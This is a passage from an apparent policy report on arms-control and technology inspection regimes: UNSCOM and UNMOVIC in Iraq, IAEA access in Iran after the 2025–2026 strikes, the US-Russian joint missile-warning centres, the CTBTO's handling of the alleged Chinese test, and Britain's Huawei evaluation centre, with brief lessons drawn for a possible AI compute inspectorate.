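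UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It made its most important discovery by checking Iraq's imports against what inspectors could account for. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but import records showed that it had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it admitted putting them into weapons.

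UNSCOM also sent disputed samples to more than one country. In 1998 an American army laboratory reported traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads, which Iraq said it had never filled with any chemical agent. UNSCOM sent further fragments to French and Swiss laboratories, which did not clearly confirm the American finding.

Iraqi officials moved documents and equipment to keep them from inspectors, so from 1996 UNSCOM listened to the Iraqi security services' radio traffic to learn how they did it. Only a few governments, chiefly the United States, Britain and Israel, could supply the listening equipment and analysts. The services that hid the weapons files also guarded Saddam Hussein against a coup, so recordings that helped inspectors could also help someone who wanted to overthrow or kill him.

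On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The next day, just after Butler had withdrawn the inspectors, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included buildings used by the security services.

Three weeks later The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had been using UNSCOM to eavesdrop on those services. In March the Post added that American technicians had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden separate listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its cameras. American officials acknowledged to reporters that their government had gained intelligence from the operation, but the administration said publicly that it had only been helping UNSCOM do its work. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed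 the inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam Hussein's movements. How much UNSCOM's leaders knew and whether the recordings helped to choose targets for the bombing remain in dispute.

Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The bombing alone might have led to that, but the spying reports also made it hard for anyone on the Security Council to argue that Iraq should readmit it. An American-led survey after the 2003 invasion largely supported UNSCOM's measurements, finding that Iraq had got rid of its chemical stockpile, mostly in 1991.

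### A second inspectorate

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Its design addressed the complaints about UNSCOM.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees |
| Salaries | Mostly paid by the lending governments | Paid by the UN from Iraqi oil revenue |
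| Intelligence | Governments gave it and, in practice, took it | Governments could give it but received none in return |
| Surveillance aircraft | Mainly American | American and French, with offers from Germany and Russia |

Iraq admitted UNMOVIC in November 2002, more because American troops were gathering nearby than because of the agency's staff rules. In less than four months, UNMOVIC's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

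This time the American government rejected the inspectors' findings. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began within days. Paying inspectors from UN funds had removed one of Iraq's reasons for distrust, but it gave the American government no reason to accept findings that conflicted with its own intelligence and plans.

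### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the finding to Iran's failure to explain uranium particles at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The Times of Israel reports that inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day (*UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety.

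On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The report also describes a September agreement in Cairo between the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, on steps for resuming inspections. By late October inspectors were working in Iran again but could not enter the bombed enrichment sites, according to Massoud (2025) in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*. On 20 November the agency's board demanded full details of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day, having taken no steps to carry it out, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

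In early February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second, much longer war. Since then the agency has inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, and between June and September it inspected nothing, as the UK government complained in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

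In September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The same three had opposed a resolution in June, when 21 states voted in favour and 10 abstained, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025:

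| Material | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Gas form (uranium hexafluoride), enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas form, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% and estimated the rest from operating records. That stock contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb, so Iran had roughly enough for ten if it enriched the material further. The agency normally tries to check such material every month. It now has a starting figure for the stock but no closing figure, so it cannot complete its accounting for any of the bombed sites.

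The gaps in the agency's knowledge go beyond uranium. Iran has declared 22 facilities, and the strikes of June 2025 left 13 of them undamaged, but the agency cannot confirm what is happening at any of them except Bushehr. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Inspectors had already lost some access before the strikes. They have been unable to visit the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the agreements that gave them wider access.

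### Iran's complaint and the agency's reply

In September, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that no country can open its sites during a war and under threat of further attacks, and that the agency had stopped inspecting first because it feared for its staff. He cited treaty law that allows a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events have made it impossible to perform. He also pointed out that the agency has never reported that Iran diverted even one gram of nuclear material, and he accused its secretariat of politically influenced reporting.

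Iran's other grievance is that the agency has not condemned the attacks. Najafi contrasted this with the agency's response to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when its governing bodies passed nearly ten resolutions, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. On 29 November 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to attacked sites until it condemned the strikes, as JNS's *Iran* reported.

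Iran has accused the agency of helping Israel and the United States to attack it. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* includes Iran's charge that Grossi passed the two countries sensitive information about its facilities. Iran has not proved this. Its suspicion grew in November 2026, when the US government offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iranian officials suggested the money could tempt inspectors to spy, and that Grossi promised in a letter to protect confidential information.

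Grossi "vigorously" rejects the charge of aiding the attacks and says nobody can believe an IAEA report would trigger military action. On the first day of the 2025 strikes, he reminded the board of earlier resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, though he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name. The agency's legal position is that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually, and he says no technical obstacle prevents them from entering the damaged sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments repeated this last point at the board's November meeting.

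Each side has a point. Iran's safety argument is strong for sites that the United States has bombed and threatens to bomb again, but weaker for a research reactor in Tehran that the 2025 strikes left undamaged. Najafi's claim that Iran never suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law. The board did not have to find that Iran had diverted even a gram of uranium. The safeguards agreement lets it act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, because otherwise a state could avoid an adverse finding by shutting inspectors out. But the clause applies equally to a state that shuts them out because it expects to be bombed.

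Nothing in the public record shows that the IAEA measured Iran's uranium dishonestly. A few days into the 2025 bombing, Grossi said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, which did not help the attackers' case. Iranian officials still have reasons to distrust the agency, even if it leaked nothing. Its reports name the facilities and state how much uranium Iran holds, and they go to every member of the board, including the United States. Both wars began after critical findings by the agency. The American government sponsors the resolutions against Iran, is the agency's largest funder and has twice bombed the sites that inspectors visit.

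An AI inspectorate would produce equally dangerous documents. To check a limit on computing power, it would need a list of the largest data centres and the number of chips in each, the same information an air force would need to choose its targets. A sealed facility that kept no readings would have less to leak, and rival governments could staff it jointly, as the OPCW uses laboratories from rival countries. Neither measure would stop a government from treating an adverse finding as grounds for an attack.

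Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reported a joint statement the three countries made in November 2026. They said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that neither would recur. Only the United States and Israel, not the IAEA, can give those assurances.

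## Shared warning centres in Colorado, Moscow and Vienna

The inspectors in Iraq and Iran worked for outside bodies. In the late 1990s the United States and Russia tried something closer to a shared secure facility, a room where officers from both countries would watch missile-warning data together. They ran one in Colorado for a few weeks and agreed to build a permanent one in Moscow, but it never opened. A centre in Vienna, run by an international organisation, collects evidence of nuclear explosions for almost every country. In 2026 it had to respond to an American accusation against China.

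### A research rocket on Russian radar

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident nuclear missile fired from an American submarine. Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes before standing down. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but according to the Jamestown Foundation (1999) the notice got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile forces' command centre.

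The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. Podvig's description of Russian military practice in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) makes that doubtful. Soviet planners apparently assumed that the United States would attack only during a crisis, when Soviet forces would already be at higher readiness. Russian commanders therefore had a strong bias against launching on a warning alone in peacetime.

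The danger was greater in a crisis. Podvig estimated that some American submarine missiles could reach Moscow in 15 minutes or less, and that Russia might not have confirmation from both satellites and radar until 10 minutes before impact. The United States would usually have 20 to 25 minutes.

American systems produced false alarms too. According to an account carried by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow, one began when someone loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a warning computer in Colorado. Missile crews were preparing to launch when American leaders looked at the raw satellite data and saw no missiles.

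By the late 1990s Russia's warning satellites were failing. Steinbruner explains in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that Washington had its own interest in helping, since a Russian mistake could destroy American cities. But a shared centre was not the only remedy. When Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, again with advance notice, Russia's missile forces detected it and correctly judged it harmless.

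### A few weeks in Colorado

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share missile-warning data. Work on a permanent centre in Moscow went slowly, so the two governments planned a temporary one in Colorado for the start of 2000, when many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail. Russia pulled out in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. It returned after considerable American prodding, and the defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000).

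The centre occupied a room at Peterson Air Force Base with clusters of computers, a large video display and a red telephone to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. It cost $4.5 million. Steinbruner writes that eighteen Russian officers worked there from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, though the Jamestown Foundation counted nineteen. Scoblic reported in *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia* that round-the-clock joint shifts were due to begin on 30 December. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

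All the electronic data came from the American warning headquarters under nearby Cheyenne Mountain. For each launch, the Americans would share seven facts:

- the time and place of launch;
- the direction of flight;
- the time and place of impact;
- the type of booster;
- whether there was one missile or several.

Russia contributed no electronic data, although its officers could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts thought Moscow did not want the Americans to learn how far its system had decayed.

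Very little happened, and Yeltsin's resignation on 31 December surprised both countries' officers more than anything on their screens. American satellites detected Russian troops firing three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, but the two sides had agreed to monitor only launches of 500 kilometres or more.

Because the watch was uneventful, it could not show whether the centre would have prevented a mistake. The Pentagon had not expected trouble. "We really do not worry about Russia," Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told The Washington Times (1999), referring to accidental launches and false warnings.

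In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country brought its own instruments to the other's test site. In Colorado, the Russians had their own people in the room but depended on American sensors. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Moscow would not rely on American information when relations were tense, Fox News reported.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Russian radar reports an attack, but the American screens show nothing. Let *w* be the chance, judging by the radar alone, that the attack is real, and *f* the chance that the Americans would falsify the screens during a real attack. If there is no attack, the screens will certainly be blank. Once the Russian officers have seen them, the chance that the attack is real is:

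*w* × *f* ÷ (*w* × *f* + 1 − *w*)

| | *w* | *f* | Chance of a real attack after seeing blank screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 50% | 90% | 47% |

The screens cut the estimated danger tenfold in calm times but barely change it in a crisis, because Russian officers would then expect an attacker to show them the same blank screens.

### The Moscow centre that never opened

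Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on the permanent Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. The White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000) contains the full memorandum. An American head and a Russian head would have equal authority, and each crew would have two officers from each country. The planned staff was 16 Americans and 81 Russians, including 50 Russian guards whom the two heads would manage together. Neither country could display its state symbols on the outer wall.

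Both countries would supply data, unlike in Colorado. They would begin with launches of their own long-range missiles and space rockets, then add shorter-range missiles, and finally certain launches by other countries. Each would send processed results in nearly real time, if possible, without identifying the satellite or radar that produced them. Neither could pass the other's information to anyone else without written permission.

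These rules protected the sensors but made the reports less useful. Steinbruner points out that the reports would give no margins of error, so neither side could properly compare them with its own readings. They would give the direction of flight only to the nearest degree, and an error of half a degree would move the projected landing point of a missile flying 8,000 kilometres by about 50 kilometres. The reports would also distinguish only between one missile and several, though a commander would urgently need to know whether "several" meant two or two hundred.

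Steinbruner proposed sharing the raw sensor output and the methods for interpreting it. The false alarm caused by the training tape supports him, since raw data exposed that mistake. Podvig thought that more links between the two systems could make an accident more likely. If one side detected an attack that the other did not report, each might suspect the other of deception, although the exchange was meant to resolve this situation. He preferred to keep missiles off alert, so that no warning could trigger an immediate launch. The two disagree about whether officers in a crisis would use extra information to correct an error or find new reasons for suspicion in it.

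The centre never got far enough to test either view. The memorandum left taxes to be settled later and barred construction until the two governments had agreed on who would pay if something went wrong. The Russians offered a former kindergarten for the centre. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System*, they wanted American contractors to pay import duties and taxes on the renovation and refused to exempt them from liability. American officials did not want to set a precedent for other projects. By June 2001 the building stood abandoned.

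Seven years later the lawyers were still negotiating. The leaked US State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records a day of talks in Moscow. When the Russians asked what damage the Americans feared, the American delegation gave the examples of a drunken visitor wrecking computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian negotiators provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other. But they wanted American contractors to buy insurance and be subject to Russian law, because the foreign ministry could not justify the contractors' immunity to parliament. The centre had still not opened when the memorandum's initial ten-year term ended in June 2010.

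Taxes and liability blocked construction, but they don't fully explain the failure. The United States took its proposed wording from a liability agreement the two governments had reached in 2006 on plutonium disposal, so they could settle such questions when they wanted to. Steinbruner gives more weight to politics. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 more committed to missile defence and less inclined to work with Russia, and his administration put the project under review. Russia objected to American missile defences, which a 1972 treaty restricted. Neither president seems to have wanted the centre enough to overrule his lawyers on taxes and liability.

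A shared AI facility would face similar disputes over contractors and customs, and a probably harder one over export controls. The two governments stated in 2000 that any equipment they sent to the Moscow centre would remain subject to their export laws. A data centre shared with China would depend on advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

### The data centre in Vienna

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations called the International Monitoring System and analyses their readings at its International Data Centre in Vienna. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases.

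The stations send their readings to Vienna, where computers look for signals and group those that could have come from the same event. A seismic wave reaches nearby stations first, so the computers can estimate its origin by finding the place and time that best fit all the arrivals. Analysts then check and correct the automatic list and issue a bulletin of events with their times, locations and sizes.

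Every member state has an equal right to the bulletins and the readings behind them. A government accused of testing can therefore examine the same evidence as its accuser, and a country without its own seismic stations can ask any expert it trusts to redo the analysis. The Moscow centre would have given each side only the other's processed results.

The bulletins describe events but do not declare that a country has broken the treaty. Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about what an event was. The CTBTO thus avoids the kind of dispute the OPCW entered when it gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks.

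In February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to the CTBTO (2026). Its designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. It can now detect explosions half that size, about 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, which is good evidence that the instruments work. But North Korea announced those tests itself, so the detections do not show whether neutral data can convince anyone when a government denies testing.

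### The American accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American undersecretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as Washington's first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test ban. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

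The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, answered the same day in a public statement. He said the network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He also gave the 500-tonne detection limit and said the tools for investigating smaller explosions would become available only when the treaty entered into force.

According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nur test site, 720 kilometres away. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network. Yeaw said there was very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion.

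Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. He said both were far below the 500-tonne level and that "with this data alone" it was not possible to assess their cause with confidence. The coordinates he published are about 59 kilometres apart, but estimated locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, compares Floyd's two statements. They are compatible but leave different impressions. A reader who missed the detection limit could take the first as clearing China, while the second left the question open. Floyd gave the limit both times, but he mentioned the two small events only after an American official had publicly described the signal. Publishing them on 6 February would have been wiser.

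Outside experts could not settle the matter either. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake usually makes rock slip sideways and produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion. But it cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, was also inconclusive.

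Decoupling makes the American claim hard to disprove. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons, far too small for the global network to identify reliably. The report also warned that a country planning such a test could not be sure how much the cavity would muffle it. We would therefore expect very weak signals whether China had carried out a well-hidden test or there had been only small earthquakes.

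The network narrowed the dispute, since a nuclear explosion that registered above 500 tonnes would have stood out in its data. Below that level, the treaty provides for consultations and, if they fail, an inspection of the site. Inspections cannot begin until 44 listed countries have ratified the treaty. Nine have not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Both the accuser and the accused are therefore delaying the procedure most likely to settle the dispute.

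Neither government publicly changed its position after Floyd's statements. On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

### Did the centres lower tension?

There is little evidence that the shared centres eased tension between rival states. The Russian and American officers in Colorado reportedly got on well, but the Jamestown Foundation thought the project reflected the tension between their countries as much as it eased it. Russia had dropped an earlier plan to host American officers in Moscow while its own were in Colorado. In 2026, data from Vienna gave the United States and China a common set of facts but did not bring them closer to agreement.

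The Colorado centre opened while Washington and Moscow were quarrelling over Chechnya, and the Moscow centre failed even though Steinbruner describes anger over Kosovo as fading by the time the presidents signed the agreement. Good relations alone therefore do not explain why one centre opened and the other failed. The Colorado centre had a deadline that nobody could postpone, and Russia had to do little for it beyond sending officers, who brought no electronic data. The Moscow project had no such deadline and would have required Russia to share its warning data and admit American staff for years. But a serious quarrel still stopped the easier Colorado project for several months in 1999, and a warning centre matters most during such quarrels.

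China does not take part even in much simpler arrangements. In August 2026, more than 40 countries led by the United States called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) reports that China rejected the call, a month after giving some Pacific countries only a few hours' notice of a submarine missile test. Unlike Russia, China has not joined a voluntary code in which 140 countries agree to announce launches in advance.

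Vienna offers the best evidence that technical cooperation, once begun, can survive worsening relations. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, but completed the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory that December. Floyd said in Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a 2026 interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that Russia was still running the stations and sending their data to Vienna. At the time, Russian experts were also among about 250 people from more than 60 countries rehearsing a test-site inspection in Namibia. Russia gives up little by staying in, since the stations monitor explosions it says it is not carrying out, and it gains readings from the rest of the world.

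## Inspecting a foreign company's technology: Huawei in Banbury, Kaspersky in Zurich and Crypto AG

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British staff searched Huawei's products for security flaws. Huawei makes equipment that telephone and broadband companies use to run their networks, and British officials feared that China could use it to spy on Britain or shut down its communications. Unlike the missile-warning centre in Moscow, which never opened, HCSEC went into operation, and its overseers published a report every year from 2015 to 2021. These reports are among the most detailed public records of one country inspecting another's technology.

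### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

BT, Britain's largest telecoms operator, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion network upgrade. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. When other operators began buying from Huawei too, the government persuaded the company to set up the Banbury centre.

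Huawei paid all the centre's costs and employed its staff, who in January 2013 were 22 British nationals with security clearance. The director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and controlled the centre's budget and hiring. The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it warned that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide, or be seen to provide, enough assurance, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

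The government's national security adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed. In the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he concluded that the staff should remain Huawei employees because they had access to its code, equipment and engineers, while outsiders would be restricted by the non-disclosure agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers. He recommended closer supervision instead, and in early 2014 the government created an Oversight Board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and telecoms companies. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The board hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered, and they found only minor lapses.

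These arrangements made the centre fairly independent of Huawei, but it was not neutral, because a British intelligence agency chose what it examined. Huawei accepted this for commercial reasons. The committee noted that cooperating in Britain would help the company prove to other governments that it could be trusted.

Huawei did lose some secrecy, the security cost *s* in the earlier game. British staff read its source code and learned of unpublished flaws in equipment that it sold around the world. From 2012 the centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But in 2019 it withheld the details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while Britain dealt with the danger. That was sensible for Britain, but a Chinese official might wonder what else GCHQ, which also spies on foreign networks, could do with such knowledge.

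### What the inspectors found

Some evaluations covered a single product, and others covered how an operator had combined several products in its network. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least every two years. In 2018 the centre moved to a new building, which both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had to approve as secure. Similarly, a warhead's owner and its inspector would both have to accept the instrument used to measure it.

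GCHQ had told the committee in 2008 that the equipment contained more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to check and be sure of finding every problem. Suppose a product has 20 serious flaws and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and an attacker may need only one that they missed.

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives examples from Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. One release of its software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used package for encrypting traffic, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

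Another example involved copying data into memory. If a program does not check that the data will fit, an attacker may be able to overwrite other memory and take control. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe copying functions, but in some places a line of code redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

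The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. The agency had strong reason to look for sabotage, so its view is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out sabotage. A deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake and would be hard to spot among several hundred of them. Accidental flaws are also dangerous, because any capable attacker can use them, including the Chinese government.

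### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, while British networks ran binaries compiled in China. If Huawei had shown the inspectors one version and compiled another, their review would not have covered the software running on those networks.

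To rule this out, inspectors have to build the product themselves:

1. Huawei supplies the source code, the compiler and other tools, and the build instructions.
2. The inspectors compile the code in Banbury.
3. They compare their binary with the one that Huawei released and the operators installed.
4. They explain any differences.

Two builds of the same source code can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may insert the date, for instance, or arrange the instructions differently because of a setting on the computer. But inspectors cannot ignore small differences, because someone could disable a password check by changing a few bytes. They also have to examine the tools, since a doctored compiler would put the same back door into both binaries and they would still match. Even a perfect match shows only that the binary came from the source code, which may still be full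 of mistakes.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only part of the source code to send to Banbury, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all of it and appears to have done so since 2017, so the inspectors had been reviewing incomplete code for about six years.

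Access to the full source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

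The NCSC and the centre chose four products for a trial. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) reported that one of them, a broadband product, now had a repeatable build. A year later, no British operator had been able to install the repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not accommodate.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC welcomed this but doubted that it would last, because Huawei still treated matching as a special project for Britain when it should have been a routine result of building software. Keeping up was also hard, because Huawei had supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators and the centre had to analyse each one.

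A neutral data centre for AI would need the same kind of match, which confidential computing is meant to provide. AI developers also change their models often, so a review of one version could soon be out of date.

### "Limited assurance"

The board's first three reports found that Britain had dealt adequately with the risks, but the fourth did not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. The board's *2016 Annual Report* and its 2017 report both described the risks as "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance".

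| Report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Builds matched | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | Specific faults fixed; no overall improvement in quality |

The pandemic kept staff out of the secure building for much of 2020, which explains most of the fall in evaluations in the last row.

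The board gave two main reasons in 2018. It could not trace the source code through to the binaries in use, and Huawei relied on another company's software that would lose normal support in 2020, although many products containing it were supposed to last longer. The NCSC also did not believe that Huawei could fix its engineering, and this soon became as important a reason. In 2018 the board asked for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station. Huawei failed to present an adequate plan in October and again four weeks later, at a meeting with the NCSC and the operators. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

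The verdict changed in 2018 partly because of judgement and partly because of new facts. The 2017 report had already described the missing source code and the failed builds, but called the risks sufficiently mitigated. The later, harsher verdicts are easier to believe because the board adopted its reports unanimously, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, although the executive knew that GCHQ could overrule an objection.

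Despite its limits, the centre gave the NCSC a fairly good understanding of the defects in existing equipment, so it could tell Huawei what to repair. The NCSC did so in 2019, after inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei repaired them on time, but added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. By the end of 2020, the company had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

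### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in 5G networks under restrictions. It excluded "high risk" suppliers from the core, the most sensitive part of the network, and limited them to 35% of the equipment that connects phones and other devices. By then the board had twice offered only limited assurance, which ministers evidently found acceptable.

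In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, cutting off its access to chips made with American technology, even those produced abroad. On 14 July Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) presents the decision as a response to the sanctions. NCSC (2020) revised its January advice on risky suppliers the same day, and its summary of the analysis attributes the change to the tightened sanctions.

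The technical argument was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips. Britain's limited assurance depended on years of experience with the old designs, and new chips would make much of that experience useless. The centre had already begun examining modified products in late 2019 and expected hardware checks to take more effort, which might mean covering fewer products. Supply was also a concern, but Huawei had offered to reserve five years' worth of stock for two British operators, according to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*.

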